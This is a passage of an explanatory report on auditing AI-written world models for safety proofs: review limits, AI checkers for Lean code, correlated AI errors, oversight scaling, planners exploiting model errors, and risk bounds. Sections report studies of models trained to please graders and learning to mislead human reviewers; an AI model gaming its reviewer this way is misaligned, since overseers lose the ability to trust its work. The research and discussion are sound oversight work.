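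But five people working for 40 hours each provide 200 hours of review. If a model has 3,000 basic events, such as a pump failing to start, that is four minutes per event. The Reactor Safety Study took roughly 112,000 hours to produce, so a 200-hour review would have allowed one hour for every 560 spent on the study. Sampling can reveal whether a team is careless, because careless work has mistakes in many places, but it is a poor way to find a single omission. If reviewers examine a random tenth of the fault trees, a mistake that occurs in only one tree has a 90 per cent chance of being in a tree they didn't examine.

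Some important failures are not in any tree. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for then flooded most of the backup generators. A reviewer could have confirmed every figure for generators failing to start without learning that water in the basement could disable them.

### Separate teams, one plant

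Reviewers who read a finished model see only one set of modelling choices. In the early 1980s, to find out how much those choices matter, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had ten teams estimate how likely a backup water supply at the French nuclear plant of Paluel was to fail when needed. Their answers differed by more than a factor of ten. The spread narrowed when all the teams used one agreed fault tree, and almost vanished when they also used the same failure data.

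This shows that the teams, who could all do the calculation, disagreed because they had drawn different trees and put different numbers in them. It also shows that an organisation can easily produce agreement by having everybody use the same tree, since their answers will then match whether or not the tree is right. If a single team had done the work, its reviewers would have seen one result and no sign of the other nine.

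Estimates of human error vary more. In a later exercise by the same centre, 15 teams from 11 countries studied how operators would behave at a German plant. Their estimates differed widely, in places by orders of magnitude, even when teams used the same method. This is partly because analysts must first decide what the operators will notice and think is happening, and the methods leave much of that to judgment.

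A later international study compared such estimates with behaviour. Thirteen teams predicted how operating crews would handle simulated accidents, and 14 real crews then went through the simulations at Halden in Norway. The teams again gave very different probabilities for the same action. Their written accounts of what would make a task hard were often more useful than the probabilities, because engineers could compare them with what the crews did. But with only 14 crews, the experiment gave little information about errors that happen once in a thousand attempts.

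A model of a power grid would also have to predict people, including repair crews, hospital staff and neighbours who might check on a patient. Suppose five teams model one district separately, and their estimates of the probability that a plan kills somebody range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Averaging the estimates could hide the disagreement, and the teams could talk themselves out of it in a meeting. Keeping all five models in the credal set, like the rival demand formulas, would be more cautious. The plan would then fail ARIA's limit of one in 10,000, and the auditors would know which two models to compare to find out why.

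## What AI assistants add to human review

In 2022, davidad gave AI assistants as one reason for thinking that people could cope with a very large formal model. Since then, AI systems have found errors in formal texts that careful experts had already approved. They also miss errors and raise false alarms, and auditors can check some of their answers much more easily than others.

### Errors left after expert review

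The best evidence comes from mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and misreadings of the paper. When a paper was unclear, they asked its authors what they had meant.

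They ran AI audits only after this, three for each file, using models from two companies. They asked the models to look for subtle errors in the statement or in any definition it relied on, and suggested testing special cases. They also asked for a simple proof or disproof, because if a hard research theorem turns out to be easy, its formal version probably doesn't match the original. People then checked the findings.

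The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 of the papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation that human review had missed. For the other 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. One of these theorems gives an upper bound on a quantity between 0 and 1, and the bound contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the theorem fails, so the paper should have included the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

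More than a fifth of the statements contained a mistake that experts in both the mathematics and Lean had missed in their own work. The statements were also fairly easy, because the team had sorted 207 papers into five levels by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean, and took none from the two hardest levels. There was no second human review for comparison, and a fresh human reader might also have caught some of the 11 mistakes. Nobody has found another mistake since the release.

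Errors are also common in Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems written in Lean. Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of unfaithful ones, about 14 per hundred statements. That count includes corrections from any source, and one statement may have needed several.

### Four kinds of help

| Help | Input | Output | Typical failure |
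|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back | a definition and the definitions it uses | the same content in plain language | the translation follows the names instead of the content |
| Searching for unfaithful definitions | a definition and an account of what it should mean | a suspected mismatch | false alarms, or an error that the AI author and the AI reviewer share |
| Ranking what to read | the whole model and its history | a reading order | an error near the bottom of the list, which nobody reaches |
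| Generating surprising trajectories | the model and a guess at what experts expect | a course of events that the model allows | surprises that come only from cautious ranges |

Prove2Me already uses back-translation to help people who don't read Lean. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, hide the programmers' comments from the translating agent and have a second agent, instead of a person, compare the translation with the source. Using separate agents guards against one agent noticing a discrepancy and ignoring it.

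An AI assistant can translate a model's Lean code into English for domain experts to check. In a grid model, a physician might read, "Every ventilator runs for eight hours after the power fails, whatever the age of its battery." The physician would probably object, although the same content in Lean might have meant nothing to them. Removing comments from the code before translation still leaves misleading names such as VentilatorBatteryHours, which the assistant may assume are accurate. Auditors could also replace the names with random strings, though this would make the English clumsier.

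davidad warned that reading an AI's output can't substitute for understanding the formal text, because such outputs are often untruthful. AI systems have become much more accurate since 2022. Even so, an auditor who reads only the translation is relying on the translator, which then belongs to the trusted base along with the proof checker.

Many auditors would have little choice but to use an AI assistant, because they don't know the formal language. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 986,391 lines of Lean for research in economics and computation, all written by AI. It includes a definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. Garg, who works in the field but is unfamiliar with Lean, admits that it isn't obvious to such a reader whether the code matches the method.

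An AI assistant that searches for unfaithful definitions can run tests as well as give its opinion, and Mei and Douglas found an error that only a test caught. An AI had formalised a statement about the zeros of a function, which the source lists in order of absolute value. The Lean version listed them in order of their real parts instead, and no such list exists. Its assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. Every AI judge in their comparison accepted the statement. A mechanical test caught the error by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless one and checking whether the proof still compiled. The same test should expose a proof of grid safety that relied on two contradictory axioms about battery life.

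### Ranking and false alarms

Ranking definitions for review makes sense if assistants can pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. Mei and Douglas tested several AI checkers on 471 formal statements about special functions, 289 of them wrong, including some they had deliberately altered. The most sensitive method, which combined AI judges with mechanical tests, missed only 5 of the wrong statements but flagged 45 per cent of the correct ones.

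False alarms matter more when errors are rare. The table below applies the same rates to a hypothetical world model with 50,000 definitions, of which 500 are wrong.

| Checker | Wrong definitions flagged | Correct definitions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 375 | 5,990 |
| GPT-5.5 | 452 | 8,712 |
| Combined method | 491 | 22,325 |

With the combined method, people would have to examine about 22,800 definitions. This saves more than half of the reading and leaves 9 errors among the definitions they skip, provided they recognise every real error the method flags. The method would probably do worse on a world model, because its numerical tests need a formula to evaluate, and evaluating a formula cannot show that a transformer's failure rate is out of date.

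Mei and Douglas reduce the burden by having further agents correct simple faults, such as a wrong sign, and leaving the harder cases to an expert. A corrected statement has to pass all the checks again. If an audit used the ranking to exempt definitions from review, those 9 errors would remain, so the ranking is again better used to assign extra readers.

### Events that surprise an expert

In davidad's 2022 plan, some of the AI modellers would search for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. Others would search for outcomes that the specification permits but people would condemn.

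An assistant might show a nurse a scenario from the model in which a district loses power for six hours on a cold night and nobody there needs help. If the nurse asks about patients on ventilators at home, the question reveals a missing causal pathway, even though the nurse has read none of the model. Of the forms of help in the table, this is the most promising for finding omissions, because the other three start from what the modellers wrote down.

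Choosing that night from millions of others is difficult. An engineer might see nothing odd in it, and an assistant that has never connected power cuts with ventilators has no reason to select it. A cautious model may also include a credal set that allows every battery in a city to fail at once. The assistant can then generate any number of bizarre nights that reveal no error, and the nurse may stop paying attention. davidad proposed the method without testing it, so its detection rate is unknown.

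### Answers people can confirm

A concrete counterexample needs no trust in the assistant. One statement in Mei and Douglas's test data claimed that a single constant C bounds the error of a certain approximation, however many terms the approximation has. The Lean version was a faithful translation, and all the AI judges accepted it. A numerical check found that the exponential function breaks the claim. With two terms, the claim for small positive z becomes

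```
z  ≤  C × z²,   so   C  ≥  1/z
```

As z approaches zero, 1/z grows without limit, so no constant can bound it. A reader can confirm this in a minute without knowing how the software found the example.

Warnings based on a test were also more reliable than warnings based on an AI's opinion. In the same dataset, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and expert review found a real defect in every one. AI judges flagged 50 such statements, but half were false alarms. People can still help filter out false alarms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that people reviewing code with an AI critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, and wrote more complete reviews than people without it.

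When an AI assistant reports that it found no errors, a reader has nothing specific to confirm. Garg notes that an AI's failure to find an error isn't sufficient evidence that there are none. How strongly the report counts as evidence depends on the assistant's detection rate for the kind of error in question, which auditors would have to measure, for example by planting errors. They would find it hard to plant a realistic sample of missing pathways, because the ones that matter are those nobody has thought of.

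People tend to give too much weight to the absence of a warning. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers the software failed to mark, specialists using it found 21 per cent, while specialists working without it found 46 per cent. Some of those using the software seem to have taken the lack of a mark to mean there was nothing to see.

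Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI assistant. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. An audit could reduce this influence by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the assistant's. That takes longer, and tired reviewers would be tempted to skip it.

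### Approving statements before anyone proves them

AI review is most useful before proofs exist, when changing a definition is still cheap. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, describe such a procedure for a Lean library about numerical computing:

1. Agents list every claim in a textbook chapter, and other agents check the list for omissions. After that, nobody can quietly drop a difficult claim.
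2. One agent writes a claim as a Lean statement, together with its definitions, but doesn't try to prove it.
3. Other agents check whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's claim, and separately whether the claim implies the Lean statement. Riskier claims get more reviews.
4. A proving agent receives the approved statement and may not change it or its definitions.
5. If a statement turns out to need correcting, it goes back for review. A change to a shared definition reopens the reviews of the claims whose meaning depends on it.

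This should prevent the drift that occurred when agents working on the quantum proof added assumptions to the theorem they were supposed to prove. Checking both directions would also help with a world model. An auditor who confirms that everyone the model counts as harmed really is harmed could still miss a patient who dies a week later because of a power cut. The auditor would find that omission only by also checking whether the model counts everyone who is harmed.

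The reviewers in this procedure are AI agents, and they judge whether implications hold rather than proving them. Garg's library has a similar procedure that ends with human review. It gathers each research paper's definitions and theorem statements, the part of the review set specific to that paper, into one compact file. A dashboard then displays the original statement beside the Lean version, a back-translation by an AI that hasn't seen the paper, and another AI's verdict. A person marks whether the Lean version matches the original. The system records who decided and when, along with a digital fingerprint of the Lean text, so that the approval doesn't carry over if the text later changes.

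Garg added an AI audit of how the statements fit together because early attempts produced statements that looked right separately but used terms in slightly different ways. An AI assistant is well suited to this because it can compare every use of "at home" across a grid model and an epidemic model, which no expert assigned to a single module would do.

People have hardly used the dashboard. By July 2026 the library had 20 fully formalised papers, but Garg writes that human checking of the translations had been sparse. Garg had formalised 14 of his own papers and still calls this checking the key bottleneck. This casts doubt on the hope that better tools will solve the shortage of readers, since the dashboard makes each judgment easier but a competent person still has to make it.

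### Technical Area 1.3

ARIA is funding tools of this kind under Technical Area 1.3 of Dalrymple's programme, which offered £14.2 million in February 2025 for these interfaces and the software behind them. The call was for ways to help experts audit and edit models, revise a model after a counterexample, and review sample trajectories, and for tools that monitor a running system for data that no longer fit the model. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed and let them inspect where a particular choice came from.

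Under the call, each project's success depends on reviews by the programme's other teams, with a decision after a year on whether it continues. Reviews by users can show that a tool is pleasant and fits their work, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people find errors. In the robot experiments, participants preferred rules in English but were no more accurate when judging them.

HASH, a British software company, leads the area. Its editor, Petrinaut, works with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events happen. In a simple example from Ink & Switch, a research lab also in the programme, a traffic light is a token moving between "red" and "green". An assistant in Petrinaut turns a plain description into a Petri net, and HASH says it can correct its own work because software can check the net before anything runs. Reviewers of patches would also need a tool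 for comparing two versions of a Petri net, which the teams' code repository lists as still in progress.

Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes a shared platform that lets the teams' modelling tools work together and keeps a history of changes. The platform also has an early menu for setting who may see or edit a document.

HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, discusses the company's work on medicine supply chains in ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026). He says that a process that looks like 10 steps may really contain 50, with 20 branches. Much of the important knowledge is in people's heads rather than in a database. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that it can take a while to discover that two people mean different things by "model" or "specification". This suggests that an assistant may do more good by interviewing nurses and repair crews than by rereading the formal text. The teams' accounts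 describe tools and pilot projects but give no detection rate for people who audit with the tools.

### Errors that two AI systems share

An AI reviewer adds little if whatever misled the AI author also misleads the reviewer. Garg acknowledges this risk in the library, where one company's coding agent did all the writing and judging. Fountoulakis and colleagues also warn that separate reviews can make the same mistake.

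Several studies have measured how similar AI systems' errors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Garg and two colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. These correlated errors are consistent with the shared failures that Ron and colleagues found in programs written by AI agents.

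Using an AI reviewer from another company is still worthwhile. Browning and colleagues mixed two companies' models in their audits, and Mei and Douglas used one company's model to translate and another's to judge. But if every model has learned from the same brochures that a ventilator battery lasts eight hours, a technician who has timed old batteries will help where another company's model won't.

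### A modeller trained to satisfy its reviewer

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that a person or a program grades highly. If auditors' approval becomes such a reward, a modeller may learn to write definitions that auditors approve but that aren't always true.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often. This suggests that more training of this kind can strengthen the tendency, though the experiment didn't involve world models or human auditors.

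In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback that rewarded answers for seeming right to people. The models became more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which human graders approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

An audit would be especially vulnerable to this because reviewers have so little time for each definition. The detection rate they measured last year might no longer apply to a modeller that has since been trained on their verdicts. Developers could keep some auditors' verdicts out of training and measure how often those auditors later find faults in definitions that the others approved. They could also reward a modeller for predicting measurements made after it has written the model, since a faulty model is less likely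 to predict those correctly than to get past a reviewer.

### When the overseer is weaker

People may eventually have to audit models written by systems far more capable than themselves or any assistant they trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating R₁ and the other system R₂, then

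```
P(overseer succeeds)  =  1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))
```

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a side rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance. An AI's rating for a particular task can differ from its rating for general ability, so the researchers measured how the two are related in four games. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers could do, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next.

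At a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent for a debate in front of a judge, 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10 per cent for finding a deliberate flaw in code, and 9.4 per cent for a simulated conflict. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

These games pit the overseer against an opponent who is trying to win, so they are weak evidence about a modeller that makes honest mistakes. Unlike in the games, the weaker side in an audit also has a proof checker, physical measurements, and the freedom to reject any definition that people can't follow. But none of these can confirm that a model includes everything important.

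## Testing the model without reading it, and what remains of the safety bound

Auditors can learn much about a model without reading it, by comparing its predictions with real events, with another model or with what experts expect. The length and difficulty of the model's text don't matter for such tests. The testers can be much less capable than the AI that wrote the model, because anyone can see that a prediction was wrong. Tests work well for errors with frequent effects but give far less assurance about errors with rare effects, and meeting a limit of one in ten thousand, like ARIA's, depends mostly on the latter.

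### What each test can reveal

To test a model on held-out data, auditors set aside some records, such as last year's faults and hospital admissions, before the modelling begins and later compare them with the model's predictions. If the model gives a range of probabilities, the observed frequency should fall inside it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a version for disasters too rare to observe. If a risk estimate implies how often smaller accidents happen, people can compare that figure with experience. For example, a grid model that gives the probability of a six-hour blackout should also give a believable number of ten-minute ones. However, an AI modeller may have seen the held-out records in training, and once the modellers have adjusted the model to fit last year's faults, auditors can't use those faults to test it again.

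Auditors can also have two teams build the model separately, then run both versions on thousands of plans. When the results differ, as they did between the teams that modelled the Paluel plant, people know where to look for errors.

Agreement is harder to interpret. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failure were instead once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still most likely show no joint failures, and testers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate that rate by a factor of more than 300.

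Auditors could also sample trajectories from the model, such as simulated days on the grid, mix them with records of real days, and ask grid operators to pick out the simulated ones. If the operators find nothing odd in 300 simulated days, implausible days are probably rare in the model. But a fatal day that occurs once in 10,000 would probably not be in the sample.

Dalrymple wants monitoring to continue after the AI has taken control, with software checking whether incoming data are consistent with the model, and especially with the claims about the environment that the safety proof relies on. If the proof assumes that demand never falls below 2.4 gigawatts, a program can compare every reading with that figure. Claims about probabilities need a statistical test. If the model allows at most a 10 per cent failure rate for home batteries and five out of ten fail, the probability of a result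 that bad is at most about 1 in 600, assuming the batteries fail independently. That would be strong evidence that the model is wrong, though it could also be very bad luck.

| Error | Held-out data | Second model | Sampled trajectories | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | yes, for conditions in the records | yes, if the teams chose different rules | yes, if experts know how such events unfold | yes, once the conditions occur |
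| Wrong parameter | yes, if it affects something recorded | yes, unless both teams used the same source | rarely | yes, if sensors measure its effects |
| Unfaithful definition | only if the records use a better definition | yes, if the teams' definitions differ | often, because experts see what the model counts as harm | no, if the monitor uses the same definition |
| Missing causal pathway | only if it operated in the recorded period | only if one team thought of it | only if an expert notices what is absent | often only after harm has begun |
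| False assumption | yes, if it failed in the recorded period | yes, if only one team made it | rarely | yes, if the monitor checks it |

Missing pathways are again the hardest to find, and a model that omits ventilators could pass all four tests. The tests are also weaker when the model is cautious. If a model allows anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent of batteries to fail, data are very unlikely to refute it, and it will hardly ever set off an alarm.

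### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose the AI runs the grid for *n* days and nobody comes to harm. If the probability of harm is *p* on each day and the days are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as their upper bound the value of *p* that would give a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05     which gives     p  ≈  3 / n
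```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean days, the bound is one in a hundred. Lowering it to one in ten thousand takes 30,000 clean days, or 82 years.

To save time, operators could run the AI in 100 districts at once, but the 30,000 district-days produced in 300 days would not be 30,000 independent trials, because one cold night affects every district. The trials must also be representative of later use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely while other drivers are still wary of it. Once those drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively, the record no longer supports the same conclusion about safety.

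Aviation has much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

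Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They start from ignorance about the failure rate and update on the evidence. After *t* hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will last another *t* hours. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only a thousand, must already be almost that confident before the test, on other grounds.

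Repairing faults during the test doesn't remove the problem, because frequent faults appear first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control program whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, so a clean record applies only to the version tested. A world model that grows through daily patches would never stay the same for 30,000 days.

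Simulation is much faster than real time. Twenty years after their paper was first submitted, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether each result is judged correctly. This is a serious limitation for testing a world model, because any simulator of the grid is itself a world model. If the simulator leaves out ventilators, thirty thousand simulated days without a failure are no evidence about what would happen to people who depend on them.

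### Plans that exploit the model's errors

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble the situations the AI will create, but a planner makes this unlikely. Suppose a planner considers 100,000 plans, of which 100 are safe, and the model classifies 99.99 per cent of them correctly. Its ten mistakes are all dangerous plans that it classifies as safe. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misclassified, but 10 of the 110 plans the model approves are dangerous, or 1 in 11. If the dangerous plans are also cheaper than the safe ones, because they spend nothing on protecting people the model omits, a planner that minimises cost will choose one of them.

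Statisticians call a milder form of this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate may be fair on average, but the highest is probably too high, because luck helped put it at the top. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies the idea to planners that search a learned model and exploit its errors. In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI learns a model of its surroundings and then plans or practises inside it. Researchers in that field call the problem model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the method's central vulnerability.

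*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. A planner trained inside a learned model came to rely on grasps that missed the cube, because the model wrongly predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not have helped, since the plan was already excellent by the model's predictions. The researchers collected the failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. For the worse of two models, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent, but the researchers could not say under what conditions the problem would return. The method also needs failures to train on, and while a robot can miss a cube hundreds of times with little harm, each failure of a grid controller may injure someone.

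A model with better predictions doesn't always produce better plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), four kinds of model differed in predictive accuracy but led to practically equal rewards with every planning method tried. The less accurate models did no noticeable damage, which is reassuring, but the result also means that auditors can't use a good score on held-out data to measure how well the resulting plans will work.

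*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy A is better than some policy B in the model but worse in reality. It proves that when the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality or gives them all the same score. A model that distinguishes some policies but misses real differences between others must therefore also put some pair in the wrong order. The result still holds if the planner considers only policies that are nearly the best.

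The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and a reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount. It also concerns rankings, while a safety proof needs only an upper limit on harm. A coarse model can give a valid limit if it never underestimates harm, even though it ranks plans badly. But the choice among the approved plans remains open to exploitation.

The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. Let ε be the largest reversal that people will tolerate, when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A simplified version of the result is that no larger reversal can occur if

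```
planning horizon  <  √( ε / δ )
```

The horizon is roughly the number of future steps that affect the planner's decision. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it is 10 steps. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, δ has to fall to 0.00001. Planning ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

This fits a case where exploitation did not appear. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual results differed only slightly on a task where a jointed pendulum has to swing upright. *Dream-MPC* attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which let it correct for the model's mistakes. People who manage a power grid often have to plan much further ahead, for a whole winter.

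### Proving safety for every model in a set

The proposed remedy is to require that a plan be safe in every model in a credal set. A planner that exploits an error in one model then fails if another model in the set lacks the error. In the comments on davidad's 2022 post, a summary of the plan describes a set that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". For any harmful plan an AI might propose, at least one model in the set should reveal the harm. Put more exactly, the set has to satisfy

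```
for every plan:   risk in reality  ≤  highest risk in any model in the set
```

No single model has to be right about everything, provided that every dangerous plan looks dangerous in at least one model. One may be accurate about batteries and another about storms. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked with worst cases in this way for two decades. MOReL, a method from 2020, treats any step into poorly known conditions as leading to a dead end, so the planner gains nothing by going there.

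But a wide credal set rules out good plans. Suppose a plan has a 0.2 per cent chance of cutting off a patient's power, and the patient is harmed if their home battery then fails. The risk is 0.002 times the battery's failure rate. If the set allows failure rates from 1 to 10 per cent, the highest risk is 0.002 × 0.1, or 2 in 10,000, which exceeds ARIA's limit. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the real risk is only 0.6 in 10,000, and the operators have rejected a good plan.

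Engineers who test some batteries might narrow the range to between 1 and 4 per cent. The highest risk then falls to 0.8 in 10,000, and the plan passes. But if they tested new batteries, while the ones in patients' homes are old and fail 15 per cent of the time, the real risk is 3 in 10,000 and a dangerous plan has passed the proof. With the wider range, the plan would have correctly failed, even though that range doesn't include 15 per cent either.

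The range of possible risk widens quickly when many quantities are uncertain. If the risk is the product of ten quantities, each known only to within a factor of two, the highest value is 1,024 times the lowest. Modellers can exclude combinations that seem absurd, such as every battery failing on the same night as every power line, but each exclusion is a new assumption that auditors have to check. According to the summary of davidad's plan, much of the work lies in finding a set wide enough to expose harmful plans but narrow enough not to rule out useful ones.

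Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that requires accurate predictions. This is a reason to expect such a model inside a dangerous AI, but it doesn't follow that people could audit one, or that a credal set they could audit would be narrow enough to approve useful plans.

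Nor does a credal set of any width stop a planner from exploiting an omission that all its models share, such as the ventilators.

### Adding the doubt to the bound

Because the set may be inadequate, the proved limit can't be the whole risk. Ord and colleagues studied the same problem in scientific reports that give a tiny probability for some catastrophe. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and people also have to consider that it may not be. For a world model, the calculation is

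```
P(harm)  =  P(harm | model adequate)   × P(model adequate)
          + P(harm | model inadequate) × P(model inadequate)
```

They call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. For a safety bound, it is enough that the real risk of the chosen plan is no higher than the proved risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proved limit is one in ten thousand, and that the auditors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is inadequate and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance that the plan will cause harm.

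```
P(harm)  ≤  0.0001 × 0.99  +  0.1 × 0.01
         =  0.000099       +  0.001
         ≈  0.0011
```

The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the proved limit, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is inadequate. A better proof would therefore hardly lower it. Even if the AI proved a limit of one in a million, the total would fall only to 0.0010.

| Proved limit | Chance that the model is inadequate | Chance of harm if it is | Total |
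|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 51 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 11 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 2 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability of a catastrophe is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. An error in the model could mean that the plan is safer than proved, but it is more likely to mean that the plan is more dangerous. Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

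The chance of harm from an inadequate model varies a great deal, as two of their historical cases show. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which any observer would see whatever the risk. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw was harmless. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. They understood the theory and knew the stakes, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

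A planner also raises the chance of harm. If people chose a plan for other reasons, an error in the model might be irrelevant to it. A planner that searches the model for plans that score well is more likely to choose one that depends on the error. An omission that is fairly harmless with a weak planner could therefore be very dangerous with a strong one.

We can use the formula to work out what an audit must deliver. Suppose the total risk has to stay within ARIA's limit of 1 in 10,000, and the proof accounts for half of that. The chance that the model is inadequate can then be at most about 1 in 2,000 if an inadequate model leads to harm 10 per cent of the time, or 1 in 20,000 if it always does.

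By the 3/*n* rule, auditors could justify a figure of 1 in 2,000 from experience alone only after approving 6,000 comparable models, none of which proved inadequate. Littlewood and Strigini use a less demanding rule for methods that have always worked so far. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, starting from ignorance, the expected probability of failure next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Ten sound audits would leave that probability at 1 in 12, and reaching 1 in 2,000 would take 1,998. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

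Auditors can combine several kinds of evidence, such as careful reading, planted errors, held-out data and a second model. Littlewood and Strigini expect such combinations to help, though not dramatically. Independent arguments are more promising. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons why black holes made there would be harmless. Several theories imply that the black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases where the one before it fails. A second safety argument for the grid would have to hold even if the world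 model were wrong.

Even then, the 1 per cent and the 10 per cent remain human judgments, so adding them to a proved limit gives an estimate of the total risk, not a mathematical guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer to state such doubts as probabilities, because people can then compare and argue about them. They also reject any fixed limit on how much reliability people can demonstrate, because the amount depends on the system and the evidence available.

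### Making the audit's task smaller

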